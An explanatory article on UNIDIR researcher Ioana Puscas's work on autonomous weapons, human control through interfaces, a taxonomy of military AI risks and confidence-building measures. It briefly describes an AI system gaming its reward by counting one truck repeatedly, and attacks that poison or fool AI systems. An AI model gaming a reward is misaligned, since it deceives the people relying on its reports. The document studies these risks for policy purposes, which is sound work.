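# Ioana Puscas on military AI risk and confidence-building measures at UNIDIR

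## Ioana Puscas, UNIDIR and the UN debate on autonomous weapons

Ioana Puscas is a Senior Researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. She writes about how military uses of artificial intelligence can fail, how people keep control over weapons that choose their own targets, and what governments that distrust each other might still agree to do about the risks. Much of this work is for diplomats. States have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action, and Puscas has written for those talks as well as for the wider debate on military AI.

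Ioana Puscas works in UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme. According to UNIDIR's profile *Ioana Puscas*, her fields are AI, machine learning, emerging technologies and how they converge, and military human enhancement (using technology to improve soldiers' abilities). She previously covered emerging technologies as Senior Research Officer at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. She has master's degrees from Central European University and the Graduate Institute of International and Development Studies.

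### A research institute inside the UN

UNIDIR was founded in 1980. It is an autonomous institute within the UN and relies on voluntary contributions, according to the Geneva Internet Platform. Its staff do research and host discussions, but they don't negotiate, and their publications don't bind states. UNIDIR has worked on autonomous weapons since 2013, and by 2021 it counted 15 in-depth studies of the subject.

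Microsoft and a changing group of governments fund UNIDIR's technology programme. Puscas's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) lists Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft as funders. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective* (2024) lists Microsoft and nine governments as funders of the programme's AI work: Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Puscas, thank Microsoft and seven governments. UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025 Neurotechnologies and their Implications for International Peace and Security* (2026) lists Microsoft and five governments: Czechia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and South Korea. None of the four publications lists the United States, China or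 Russia.

Some of these funders also take part in the talks that the research is for. Puscas presented her interface study on 25 July 2022 at an online side event for delegates. UNIDIR's *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists the other speakers as the institute's deputy director, an official from the German foreign office and a Dutch diplomat. The German and Dutch governments had both helped to pay for the study. This overlap is ordinary for a policy institute, and UNIDIR names its sponsors in each paper. It helps explain why Puscas's papers open with a disclaimer that the views are the author's alone and not necessarily those of the UN, UNIDIR, its other staff or its sponsors. UN member states disagree sharply about autonomous weapons, and without the disclaimer a delegate could present a researcher's suggestion as the UN's position.

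Even with the disclaimer, readers could confuse what Puscas recommends with what she only offers for discussion. In the 2024 report, she lists possible measures to start a conversation and says that the list is "not prescriptive" and need not reflect a UNIDIR position. A state that rejects a measure on the list is therefore not necessarily rejecting something Puscas argued for.

### The Geneva talks

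The forum she writes for grew out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that opened for signature in 1981 and took effect in 1983. The treaty restricts or prohibits particular weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It had 125 member states by 2017, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

CCW members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then decided to set up a formal body, according to *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). LAWS stands for "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the usual UN term. The new body, the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (GGE), first met from 13 to 17 November 2017. Teicher's *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (2025) reports that 86 countries attended, along with many non-governmental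 organisations, of which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was the most visible. Every CCW member state belongs to the group, and UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts* adds that other states, international organisations, civil society and academics may attend.

The group began without an agreed definition of autonomous weapons and went years without one. UNODA (2023), in a background note for a student Model UN conference, characterised them only broadly, as weapons that use autonomy to select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Two years later the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the talks, had a fuller definition, but it was provisional until everything else was settled. In a footnote to the interface study, Puscas describes a borderline case in which a weapon uses machine learning to find and classify a target, then shows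 the result to an operator, who decides whether to fire. She does not count that system as autonomous. Some of its functions are autonomous to some degree, but a person decides whether to engage.

What the group did manage to agree on is a list of 11 Guiding Principles. Ten date from 2018, and the CCW's members adopted the full set in November 2019 as an annex to their annual report. The first four carry most of the weight for Puscas's subject:

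- International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to all weapon systems, autonomous ones included.
- Humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
- Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of such weapons complies with international law.
- States must ensure accountability for developing and using these weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command.

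Another principle is to avoid describing the technology in human terms. The last one, which the GGE on LAWS (2019) quotes in its chair's summary, is that the CCW is a suitable place for the discussion because the convention is meant to balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns.

Puscas builds on Principle (c), the third item on that list and the only one added in 2019. Under it, human–machine interaction can take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, and its "quality and extent" depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. The principle defines the purpose of the interaction but not how much is required, and the group itself concluded in 2019 that the type and degree of interaction needed further clarification.

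The significance of the principles is disputed. Article 36, a campaigning organisation, pointed out that the 2019 list differed from the 2018 one by a single paragraph. It also objected when France and Germany began to present the list as a "political declaration", which in its view let the two governments claim to have made good on earlier assertions. The complaint has some force, because the principles record only that existing law applies and that people stay responsible, and a state can affirm both while opposing any new rule.

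The group has struggled to agree on new rules. In November 2018, at the same meeting that endorsed the first principles, CCW members could not agree to open a formal process towards a legal instrument, the Arms Control Association reported. In 2021 the group met three times to consider a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, clearer guidance on existing obligations, or no further legal measures. It could not reach consensus even on how to write up its conclusions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The next year a group of states submitted a roadmap towards a new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons. In June 2022, a few weeks before Puscas launched her interface study, Reaching Critical Will's *Informal discussions of the GGE on autonomous weapons consider human control* (2022) reported that states were still divided over whether rules should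 be binding or voluntary. Because the group decides by consensus, a determined minority can hold up everyone else.

### Three ways to keep a human in control

Human control was a more promising topic, because states on both sides of the treaty question accepted that some was necessary. They used different terms for it ("meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgement") and meant different things by them. Puscas uses just "human control" in her study because the technical literature does. She says "meaningful human control", which Article 36 introduced, has been very influential, but thinks its legal and practical ambiguities remain unresolved.

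The most useful attempt to say what control consists of came from outside the UN. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, wrote for SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), after a two-day expert workshop in Stockholm. They start from a feature that sets these weapons apart. With an ordinary weapon, someone picks a target and fires. An autonomous weapon responds to its surroundings after somebody has switched it on, so at the moment of activation the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. The law nonetheless requires the user to be reasonably certain of the effects of an attack and able to limit them. Boulanin and colleagues propose to close that gap with a combination of three kinds of control:

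1. Limits on the weapon. Designers and commanders can restrict the types of target and the task, cap how long and over what area the weapon operates, constrain its effects, and build in ways to deactivate it or make it fail safely.
2. Limits on the environment of use. A force can use the weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, or keep them out for as long as the operation lasts.
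3. Human–machine interaction during use. Someone supervises the weapon and can intervene when necessary.

The first two can take effect before anyone launches the weapon. The third matters when the plan turns out to be wrong, for example when a road that was empty in the morning has a bus on it by noon. None of the three depends on a particular technology, which is a large part of why they appeal to people trying to write lasting rules. Boulanin and colleagues also accept that ethics may demand tighter limits than the law does, especially for weapons aimed at people.

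The chair of the GGE soon used much the same three elements in a summary of the 2020 discussions, as a basis for further work. The summary was the chair's own text, not one the group had agreed (UNODA lists no group report for 2020, because of the pandemic), so it is evidence of the scheme's influence more than of consensus. By 2022 Puscas was describing the three modes as widely accepted practical limits on autonomous weapons. In her interface study she took up the third, asking what an operator's screens and controls can contribute.

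### Confidence-building measures

Her other main subject is confidence-building measures (CBMs), which come from an older branch of diplomacy. CBMs are voluntary steps that states plan in advance to lower military tension and build mutual trust, so that a crisis does not turn into fighting. A state can adopt one alone, with a rival, or in a large group.

States used confidence-building measures for centuries before the term existed, but the modern practice took shape during the Cold War. Puscas tells its history in the 2024 report. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their leaders for use in a military crisis. The hotline had two telegraph links, one by wire and one by radio, and the two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted military activities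 in international waters and provided for notice of naval exercises.

The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Thirty-five states agreed to voluntarily exchange information about major military activities, notify each other of them and let observers watch. Troops massing near a border could be on an exercise or preparing to invade, and a neighbour who heard about the exercise weeks ago and has an officer there watching it is less likely to misjudge it. But states could still deceive each other, and the Stockholm Document of 1986 added measures that could be verified. The Vienna Document of 1990 provided for on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military information.

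Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are not guaranteed to work. In her 2022 framing paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas lists common problems: states carry out only the parts they like, cheat, or change course after a change in domestic politics. CBMs are voluntary, which makes them hard to enforce and often hard to verify, but has also at times persuaded states to join. They also do not address the causes of a conflict, and they need not restrict a country's development of AI.

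That last feature makes CBMs attractive to governments that want no new limits and makes supporters of a treaty wary. Puscas found backing for CBMs on both sides of the GGE, for opposite reasons, so an observer can infer very little from a state's support about what it ultimately wants. Pakistan held that CBMs make sense alongside binding rules, which they complement but cannot replace. Türkiye wanted to prioritize them as part of a step-by-step approach. The United Kingdom argued in 2023 that a binding instrument could not adequately meet the need for risk mitigation and confidence-building, but added that CBMs did not rule out a later treaty.

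In the framing paper, Puscas bases her case for CBMs on the range of risks that military AI creates. She calls a blanket ban on AI technologies "both unfeasible and unrealistic", and she argues that whatever the GGE produces cannot deal with every risk, since armies also use AI for logistics, planning and intelligence. This is not an argument against a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would govern only one use of AI, and she says outright that CBMs cannot replace binding instruments.

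### Main papers

The exact dates for 2024 come from UNIDIR's *Publications List 2024* (2025). The list includes work by her programme and with colleagues.

- July 2022: *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on interfaces as a means of human control.
- 2022: *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Framing Paper*, the plan for a project that would first map risks and then look for measures.
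- 12 October 2023: *AI and International Security*, her taxonomy of the risks.
- 31 July 2024: *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective*, which includes a survey of states.
- 24 October 2024: her programme's draft guidelines for states that are writing a national strategy on AI in security and defence.
- 6 November 2024: *Large Language Models and International Security*, a primer on the defence uses and possible misuse of the models behind chatbots.
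- July 2025: *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a policy road map with five UNIDIR co-authors.

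## Human control and the risks of military AI: the studies of 2022 and 2023

### What an interface can do

An interface is what an operator uses to monitor and command a machine, including buttons, touchscreens, dashboards and the software behind them. For someone controlling a drone from far away, it may be the only view of the place where the weapon is. In her 2022 study, Puscas gives the example of an operator who enters a target's coordinates and receives the system's own coordinates and an estimate of collateral damage. If something looks wrong, the operator can adjust the settings, override the weapon or switch it off.

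Diplomats in the GGE therefore had good reason to list interfaces among the means of human control. Puscas, who interviewed eight experts for the study, agrees that interfaces matter, but says they must be usable, meaning that operators can achieve their aims with them, and that operators must be trained to use them well. Much of the study explains why both requirements are harder to meet as weapons become more autonomous.

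A US Defense Department directive requires interfaces to be "readily understandable to trained operators", and the GGE's 2019 report has similar wording. Puscas worries that people will read this as a call for simple displays, which may only hide the complexity underneath. A better test of usability is whether the display suits the task. Studies of reconnaissance drones found that operators wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it where the mission needed it, and had little interest in steering the aircraft, so designers made interfaces without direct control of roll, pitch and yaw. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, after a confusing display helped lead its crew to mistake the plane for a fighter. The crew also trusted the ship's Aegis combat system too much to question it.

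Even with a good display, nobody can watch a machine for hours while nothing happens and then reliably take over within seconds. Mica Endsley, a specialist in automation whom Puscas interviewed, has described an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to notice something critical and take control when they need to. Designers can prompt operators to check the system or ask them to search for particular objects. But Endsley advised giving people meaningful tasks, and another expert pointed out that some people are better at long watches than others.

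Some of the study's most useful evidence comes from cars, because civilian researchers have studied self-driving vehicles closely. In early work, researchers found what they called an "unsafe valley of automation" between partial and high automation, where drivers crash because they think the car is handling more than it is. The danger comes from misjudging the level of automation and from switching between levels; the researchers did not conclude that more automation is more dangerous in itself. It is uncertain how well this applies to weapons. A driver can at least see the road, while a weapon's operator may be far from the scene and under attack. But armed forces can select and train their operators far more strictly than carmakers can select drivers.

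Training gets harder still if the weapon keeps learning. Operators form a mental model of a system, which is what they expect it to do and where they expect it to fail. Mennatallah El-Assady, another interviewee, said that with a system that keeps learning, three things change at once: the operator's mental model, the facts on the ground and the AI itself. The weapon may also learn different things in the field than it did on the training ground, so operators have no fixed version to practise on. Puscas suggests changing how long training lasts and how often forces update it, and explicitly teaching operators where the system is weakest. Some designers would also have the system alert its operator when it needs input or cannot determine the answer. All of this is less pressing for a weapon whose software stays fixed after testing.

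### When explanations weaken control

An obvious remedy is to build explanations into the interface. Explainable AI is the field concerned with making how AI systems work understandable to people, often through dashboards that show part of the process or a chart of probabilities. Puscas sees some value in this. Studies have found that people perform better, including when they take over from a system, if the display shows them how uncertain the system is.

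But she also found that a dashboard could make things worse in several ways. Most of the methods available in 2022 made sense mainly to machine-learning experts. Reading an explanation takes time, which an operator in combat may not have. And a persuasive explanation can discourage someone from checking a wrong answer.

Her best example is a screen that shows an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target. Is that enough to attack? What does the other 13% consist of? Would the operator choose differently if the screen said "13% uncertainty"? Matthew Johnson, one of her interviewees, dismissed such a display as an AI that "mimics a relationship with the human via numbers". These doubts are compatible with the finding that information about uncertainty helps. Knowing that a system is unsure helps a person decide whether to look again or take over, but it does not determine how sure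 that person must be before attacking.

If a system were fully explainable, the blame for any error could also fall entirely on the operator, who would apparently have had all the information. Puscas thinks this could place too much responsibility on one person, since nobody can hold the AI to account.

She also cites an objection that goes beyond screen design. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, argues that most of the debate treats weapons as tools that leave their users' agency intact. That assumption is much less reasonable for software that shapes what the user sees and which options seem open than it is for a rifle. One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles that aimed to acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. The software draws up a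 list of "objects of interest" and sets the pace, while the operator picks from the list and still decides whether to fire.

Puscas mentions this argument only in a footnote, though she later urges the GGE to discuss what "human–AI teaming" means for control. Her evidence supports a good part of the argument, since an operator who is tired, trusts the system and has seconds to react isn't using it the way a soldier uses a rifle. But Puscas treats control as something that design and training can strengthen, whereas Schwarz questions whether people can have morally adequate control over such systems at all. If Schwarz is right, better screens will achieve little, and more will depend on the limits that commanders set before launch.

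### How the 2023 taxonomy works

The October 2023 report widened the subject from the controls of one weapon to the ways AI could endanger international security. Puscas used technical and policy literature and interviewed seven experts, including Dan Hendrycks, Helen Toner and Andrew Lohn. She borrowed part of the report's structure from a taxonomy of security risks for commercial space missions. Four outside reviewers read the report.

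The report covers risks that could make armed conflict more likely, cause accidents or escalation, have effects that states struggle to contain, or worsen relations between states. Puscas sorts these risks into two clusters of three, the first on the technology and the people using it and the second on the consequences for global security.

The first cluster, safety risks, covers unintended failures. One common cause is brittleness. A program that has learned to recognise ships from thousands of pictures may fail when the weather changes. Another cause is a badly specified task. Puscas imagines a system that earns a reward for each military truck it detects, and learns to circle a small area and count the same truck repeatedly. These examples describe fairly narrow systems. She already noted in 2023 that large language models coped better with unfamiliar material, though she thought this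 ability brought its own safety problems. A paper carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) still described AI as vulnerable to errors, even in fields that have long used it, and raised particular concern about sensitive military uses such as sensor and firing networks.

Cybersecurity risks come from deliberate attacks. An attacker may try to extract information about an AI system, distort its training or its inputs, or slow it down until it is useless. In one well-known experiment, researchers made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier identified as a rifle. Defences make attacks harder, but Puscas reports that closing one gap often leaves others open or reduces performance too much. Developers can't always patch an AI system like ordinary software and may have to retrain it.

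The third category, human–machine interaction, is also the subject of the interface study. People can misuse a system that works as designed if they trust it too little and ignore good advice, or trust it too much, which is known as automation bias. This bias produces two kinds of error: operators miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or they follow a wrong recommendation. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, whose research Puscas cites, hypothesise that people who know least about AI are the most averse to it, people who know a little trust it too much, and the bias levels off among those who know a lot. If they are right, a short course on AI could make an operator more prone to automation bias than no course at all.

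The main military example is from 2003, when the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. They had confusing displays and poor training, and they trusted the system "without question", though investigators did not find them negligent. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the Army, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

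Puscas says the cause was not a failure of the system itself, but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of her account. Operational training had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and nobody fixed the problem or added it to the training protocols. The case therefore also belongs under safety, because the system had a known flaw that its operators were not equipped to catch.

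### From faulty machines to conflict between states

In the second cluster, miscalculation means acting on a wrong reading of an adversary or a situation. Puscas's chief example is intelligence work. By one estimate she cites, open sources account for 80 to 90 per cent of intelligence activity in many countries. They provide far more material than analysts can read, which makes language models attractive for summarising it and drafting reports. She warned that these models do not understand cause and effect as people do and could give senior officials useless or harmful results. Erik Lin-Greenberg, one of her interviewees, asked whether intelligence reports should disclose that AI wrote them.

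Her account of the models dates from 2023, seven months after OpenAI introduced GPT-4. Models have improved much since then, and her description of their reasoning is no longer a reliable guide to what they can do. The case for disclosure holds up better. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are more convincing, and an official who doesn't know where a report came from can't judge how to check it.

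Escalation is an increase in the scope or intensity of a conflict. It may be deliberate, or accidental, as when someone uses a weapon incorrectly. It may also be inadvertent, as when a state acts on purpose but does not realise that its adversary regards the act as escalatory. In one of Puscas's scenarios, an air-defence system mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a missile attack and begins launching interceptors eight seconds later. Other states detect the launch and may order a counter-attack.

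Accidental wars have been fairly rare, because leaders in a crisis have usually looked for a way out. Puscas feared that machines reacting to each other at speed would leave leaders no time to find one. She expected nuclear-armed states to be slow to bring AI into nuclear command and control because the technology was too unpredictable, but thought they were more likely to use it in early-warning systems. Governments keep most of this work secret, so outsiders can't tell how far any of them has gone.

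The last category, proliferation, covers the spread of weapons and of AI itself. Once written, software is easy to adapt and hard to keep from other states or armed groups. Puscas points to loitering munitions, which can hover over an area and track targets before they strike. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark catalogued 24 such weapons, and their work suggests that manufacturers keep adding autonomous functions. Some of these functions are switched off for now, and Puscas worries that a force under pressure in wartime would activate them.

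### A drone crosses the border

One of her scenarios shows how the categories connect. A state sends a surveillance drone to watch a contested border. The drone navigates by camera as well as by satellite, so jamming alone will not throw it off course. Its vision system fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and settlements, and the drone strays into the neighbour's airspace at a time of high tension. The neighbour may take this for a provocation or an attack and immediately respond with force.

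Puscas places the scenario under safety and does not develop it, but the other categories help explain how the fault could lead to fighting. The fault is brittleness, since the software can't cope with terrain unlike that in its training data. An operator could still turn the drone back, but one who has watched many uneventful flights may react too late, especially if the interface gives no sign of trouble. Similar problems contributed to a fatal self-driving car accident in 2018, which Puscas describes elsewhere in the report. The car did not alert its safety driver when its vision system was performing poorly, and it could not detect that the driver was distracted.

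Officers across the border know that the drone has entered their airspace but not why. It could be a malfunction, a deliberate probe or the work of a third party that has tampered with the software. Suppose an AI tool labels the flight hostile and the officers, short of time, miscalculate by accepting the label. They shoot the drone down, which they consider a mild response because nobody is aboard. The drone's owner sees an attack on its forces and retaliates. The crossing was accidental, but the escalation was inadvertent, because the neighbour fired on purpose and misjudged how its rival would react. Proliferation makes this sequence more likely, because cheaper drones mean more flights near more borders.

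The developers could have prevented the crossing by testing the drone over similar terrain, or the designers by adding a warning to the operator's screen. Once the drone has crossed the border, its owner has to convince a suspicious neighbour that it was a mistake.

### What the scheme adds and leaves out

Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) had already divided these risks into ethical and legal, operational, and strategic risks in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force based on research from 2017 and 2018. Puscas notes that the study assesses risk from the perspective of the United States, and its research questions support her reading. One was whether ethical or cultural limits gave China, Russia or the United States weaknesses that others could exploit. Lohn, whom Puscas interviewed, and Benjamin Boudreaux, who reviewed her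 report, both co-wrote the RAND study. Black, Eken and colleagues (2025), also at RAND, examined the emerging risks and opportunities of military AI for a British audience in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*.

Her scheme is more helpful for working out who should fix what. A broad label such as "operational" can cover a malfunctioning drone, a hacked drone and a drone whose operator wasn't paying attention. She separates these cases, which need better testing, better security and better training respectively. Her second cluster also suits a project meant to get rivals talking, because it concerns dangers that rival states share, whereas Morgan and colleagues were advising one side.

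The trade-off is that ethics and law no longer have their own category. In another of her scenarios, a third party tampers with a weapon's data, the system mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles, and its operators approve the strike. She lists escalation and mistrust as the consequences, and mentions the breach of the laws of war in a footnote. An unlawful killing that raised no tension between states would have no obvious place in the scheme.

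The taxonomy also contains no probabilities or ranking. Puscas quotes a definition of risk from the US standards agency NIST that combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, but she estimates neither. She deliberately left priorities to the states and others who would design the measures. This limits how governments can use the report, because it lists both a stray drone and an autonomous nuclear launch as incident scenarios without indicating which deserves money or attention first.

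Puscas says that the categories overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable because the first cluster mostly covers causes and the second mostly covers effects, and a serious incident will have both. A count of incidents by category would include many of them twice, so the scheme works better as a checklist for tracing how an incident might develop.

The evidence behind the categories is uneven. Puscas cites real accidents with known causes for human–machine interaction, but she relies largely on experiments for cyberattacks, and her cases of AI causing escalation are hypothetical. She concedes in her conclusion that the worst outcomes remain partly speculative and calls for caution, particularly about escalation and proliferation. On proliferation, the full report says that only small barriers separate designing a toxic molecule on a computer from making it. *AI Risks Taxonomy*, the short version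 of the report, is more careful and says that a computer result may not translate easily into a physical weapon.

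## Confidence-building measures for AI: the project of 2022 to 2024

The taxonomy was the first half of a project that Puscas had outlined in her 2022 framing paper. In the second half, she looked at which voluntary arrangements might help governments address the risks, and in May 2024 she put ten ideas to a group of diplomats.

### Why existing efforts fell short

Puscas dismissed a blanket ban on AI as unrealistic and, in the framing paper, examined what states were already doing. She counts a national AI strategy as an early confidence-building measure because publishing one signals that a government intends to build safe and reliable systems. But in 2022 most states had no strategy, few had one for defence, and fewer still had plans for carrying it out. A strategy also does less to build confidence if a country's rivals follow different standards. In the 2024 report, Puscas added that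 strategies do not by themselves build trust between adversaries, open a channel of communication between them or settle how they would handle an incident involving AI.

She credited the GGE's talks with creating what the researcher Frank Sauer called a "soft proto norm", since no government can now consider giving a machine the critical functions of a weapon without hearing the objections. But the group concentrated on those functions, and although one of its guiding principles calls for risk assessments, each state decides how to do them.

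Puscas also described "risk multipliers", which can make a confrontation worse even when the AI works properly. In a border skirmish, an autonomous system might automatically respond with force where an experienced commander would have tried to de-escalate. Competition adds to the danger because a military that fears falling behind may field a system before testing it fully.

Puscas took much of this from *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. They thought that talk of an AI arms race was overblown and worried more about a race to the bottom on safety. They wrote that soldiers can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but that even the most advanced AI could not understand guidance that broad. That argument is weaker now because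 language models cope with vague instructions far better. They also worried that nobody could recall a drone that had lost its communication link, even after political leaders had agreed to a ceasefire, and that concern still holds.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

The most concrete proposal in the framing paper also came from Horowitz and Scharre. They suggested an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave around each other, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and hold consultations between their militaries when questions arose. They might also set up a hotline for incidents as they happen.

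The proposal would be easier to verify than most limits on military AI, because outsiders can see what a drone does but not its code. Horowitz and Scharre also looked for rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. For example, if every country declared that its autonomous ships would never fire first but would always fire back, nobody would gain by shooting at one unless they wanted a fight.

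Horowitz and Scharre's own historical examples show how such rules can fail. Submarines in the First World War had to surface and expose themselves to follow the old rules on attacking merchant ships, and the rules collapsed. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued. India and China had CBMs for their disputed border and still clashed there in 2020, but both sides generally avoided using firearms, in line with earlier agreements, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably kept the death toll down.

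Researchers disagree about how much of the Cold War model to keep. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that Cold War measures were unlikely to succeed unless states adapted them to current conditions. Miotto, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, is more willing to build on that document, the current version of the European agreement on exchanging military information. Puscas thinks older CBMs can show where rivals have found common ground, but doubts they can serve as templates for a technology with so many uses.

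### Lessons from other fields

Between the two papers, the project expanded from military uses of AI in 2022 to AI in international peace and security more broadly by 2024, including civilian research and the misuse of AI to make biological weapons. The wider scope suited the risks in the taxonomy, but it also meant that companies and scientists would have to take part in some of the measures.

In the 2024 report, Puscas sorts CBMs into three types, using examples from fields where talks were further along:

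- Transparency measures give other states information. Governments exchange policies and data, announce risky activities and invite visitors. UN experts on outer space, for example, recommended giving notice of launches and of manoeuvres that might endanger other spacecraft.
- Cooperation measures put people in touch, through named contact points, regular consultations and training for states with less expertise.
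- Constraint measures set limits. The 1999 version of the Vienna Document restricted how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state could hold within three years.

Constraint measures have been less common in global talks than in regional or bilateral ones. Puscas calls a measure a constraint only where states explicitly agreed to a limit. She therefore counts a promise to announce troop movements as a transparency measure, even though it implies a promise not to move troops unannounced.

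She also asked UNIDIR colleagues what had gone wrong elsewhere. The Biological Weapons Convention has the most discouraging record. Its members have forms for reporting on laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes, but they submit them rarely and inconsistently. Some governments lack trained staff, though her colleagues considered unwillingness the bigger problem. Even a government acting in good faith may file wrong information because it is short of time or its agencies have not coordinated, and such errors can create the suspicion that the forms are meant to reduce. Scientific change could also make the forms outdated, a problem that would probably arise sooner with AI.

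Progress on confidence-building measures for outer space stalled as governments struggled to reconcile openness with secrecy. Commercial operators, who had investments to protect, worked out their own best practices. In cybersecurity, outsiders can hardly see what a state is capable of, so talks depend on what governments choose to report about themselves. Some cyber specialists complained that diplomats were repackaging existing technical standards. UNIDIR later returned to the comparison with cybersecurity in *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026).

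Puscas argues that states have a reason to keep promises they could break without legal penalty, because breaking them has political consequences. When states abruptly gave up long-standing practices, such as reporting on their nuclear activities, others reacted sternly. This is a fair argument for practices that are decades old, but a new measure on AI would have no such history. The biological weapons forms also suggest that states can neglect a commitment for years with little consequence.

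Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, builds on Puscas's report and is more hopeful. She notes that AI is hard to assess even inside a physical weapon, but argues that exchanging information can work without verification if the measures focus on behaviour and communication. Her argument is much more convincing for conduct that others can observe, such as how a drone behaves near a border, than for a state's account of how thoroughly it tested the software.

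### Ten measures for discussion

Puscas then lists ten possible CBMs, which she offers for discussion, not as recommendations, partly to find out how far states would go.

1. **National strategies.** States without an AI strategy commit to writing one, and others share their experience.
2. **AI safety standards.** Technical experts work on common definitions and standards, possibly in a new international forum.
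3. **Legal reviews.** States publish an outline of how they check that new AI-enabled weapons are lawful, or pay to train reviewers.
4. **Military-to-military talks.** Armed forces discuss doctrine, rules of engagement and scenarios that could escalate.
5. **Civilian research.** States fund work on AI safety and cybersecurity, and encourage unofficial exchanges between scientists.
6. **Domain-specific measures.** States identify the riskiest uses of AI and agree on principles for them, which could include staying out of some areas altogether.
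7. **A code of conduct for autonomous weapons.** It could set red lines and ways to avoid unintended escalation.
8. **Testing.** States voluntarily publish best practices and lessons learned.
9. **Non-proliferation.** States tighten domestic controls and raise the risks of AI in other disarmament bodies.
10. **A new group of governmental experts.** It would meet regularly to work out CBMs for AI.

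Under most of these measures, states would talk, publish or train people. Only the sixth and seventh would clearly limit what a state does with AI. Horowitz and Scharre had discussed more specific measures, including marking autonomous vehicles with lights or radio signals, keeping them out of certain areas, and requiring human control over every nuclear launch. Puscas's broader wording is easier for states to accept, but it would make it harder to tell whether they had complied.

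Even a modest measure can have a drawback. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that sharing methods for testing AI, if it succeeds, makes a rival's weapons more reliable and therefore more effective. A government would have to decide whether it feared those weapons more than the accidents that less reliable ones might cause.

The list also has no hotline, which the owner of a stray drone would need most urgently. Puscas mentions incident reporting as a way to start work on AI safety, and workshop participants discussed a mechanism for signalling that a system had behaved unexpectedly, but neither became an option that states could score.

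### What the diplomats said

UNIDIR held the workshop behind closed doors at the end of May 2024, with delegates from all of the UN's regional groups. It followed the Chatham House Rule, so Puscas reports what people said without naming them or their countries.

One difficulty was that AI has no agreed definition and is not a single technology. Some replied that states had developed CBMs for outer space without defining a space weapon. That precedent is only partly helpful, because a rocket launch is an obvious event to announce, whereas an army can add AI to an existing weapon through a software update. States would still have to agree on which updates were worth reporting.

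Delegates also discussed where to begin. Regional CBMs had worked well in cybersecurity, and some recent AI initiatives had started outside the UN. But participants warned that small groups would develop local standards that would be impossible to spread later, and that malicious actors would move to countries without constraints. Several wanted more help for states that do not develop AI themselves. Some were also concerned that a discussion of risks would overlook the benefits, such as better protection of civilians in war.

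Delegates then scored each option twice from 1 (none) to 4 (high), once for how politically acceptable and feasible it was and once for its likely positive impact. There were 16 options because six of the ten measures came in two versions. The table gives six of the averages that Puscas reports, with the difference between the two scores.

| Option | Acceptability | Impact | Impact minus acceptability |
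|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commit to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 | −0.4 |
| Fund civilian research on AI safety | 3.3 | 2.8 | −0.5 |
| Military-to-military talks on escalation scenarios | 3.4 | 3.5 | +0.1 |
| Domain-specific measures | 3.2 | 3.6 | +0.4 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| New expert group on CBMs | 2.5 | 2.7 | +0.2 |

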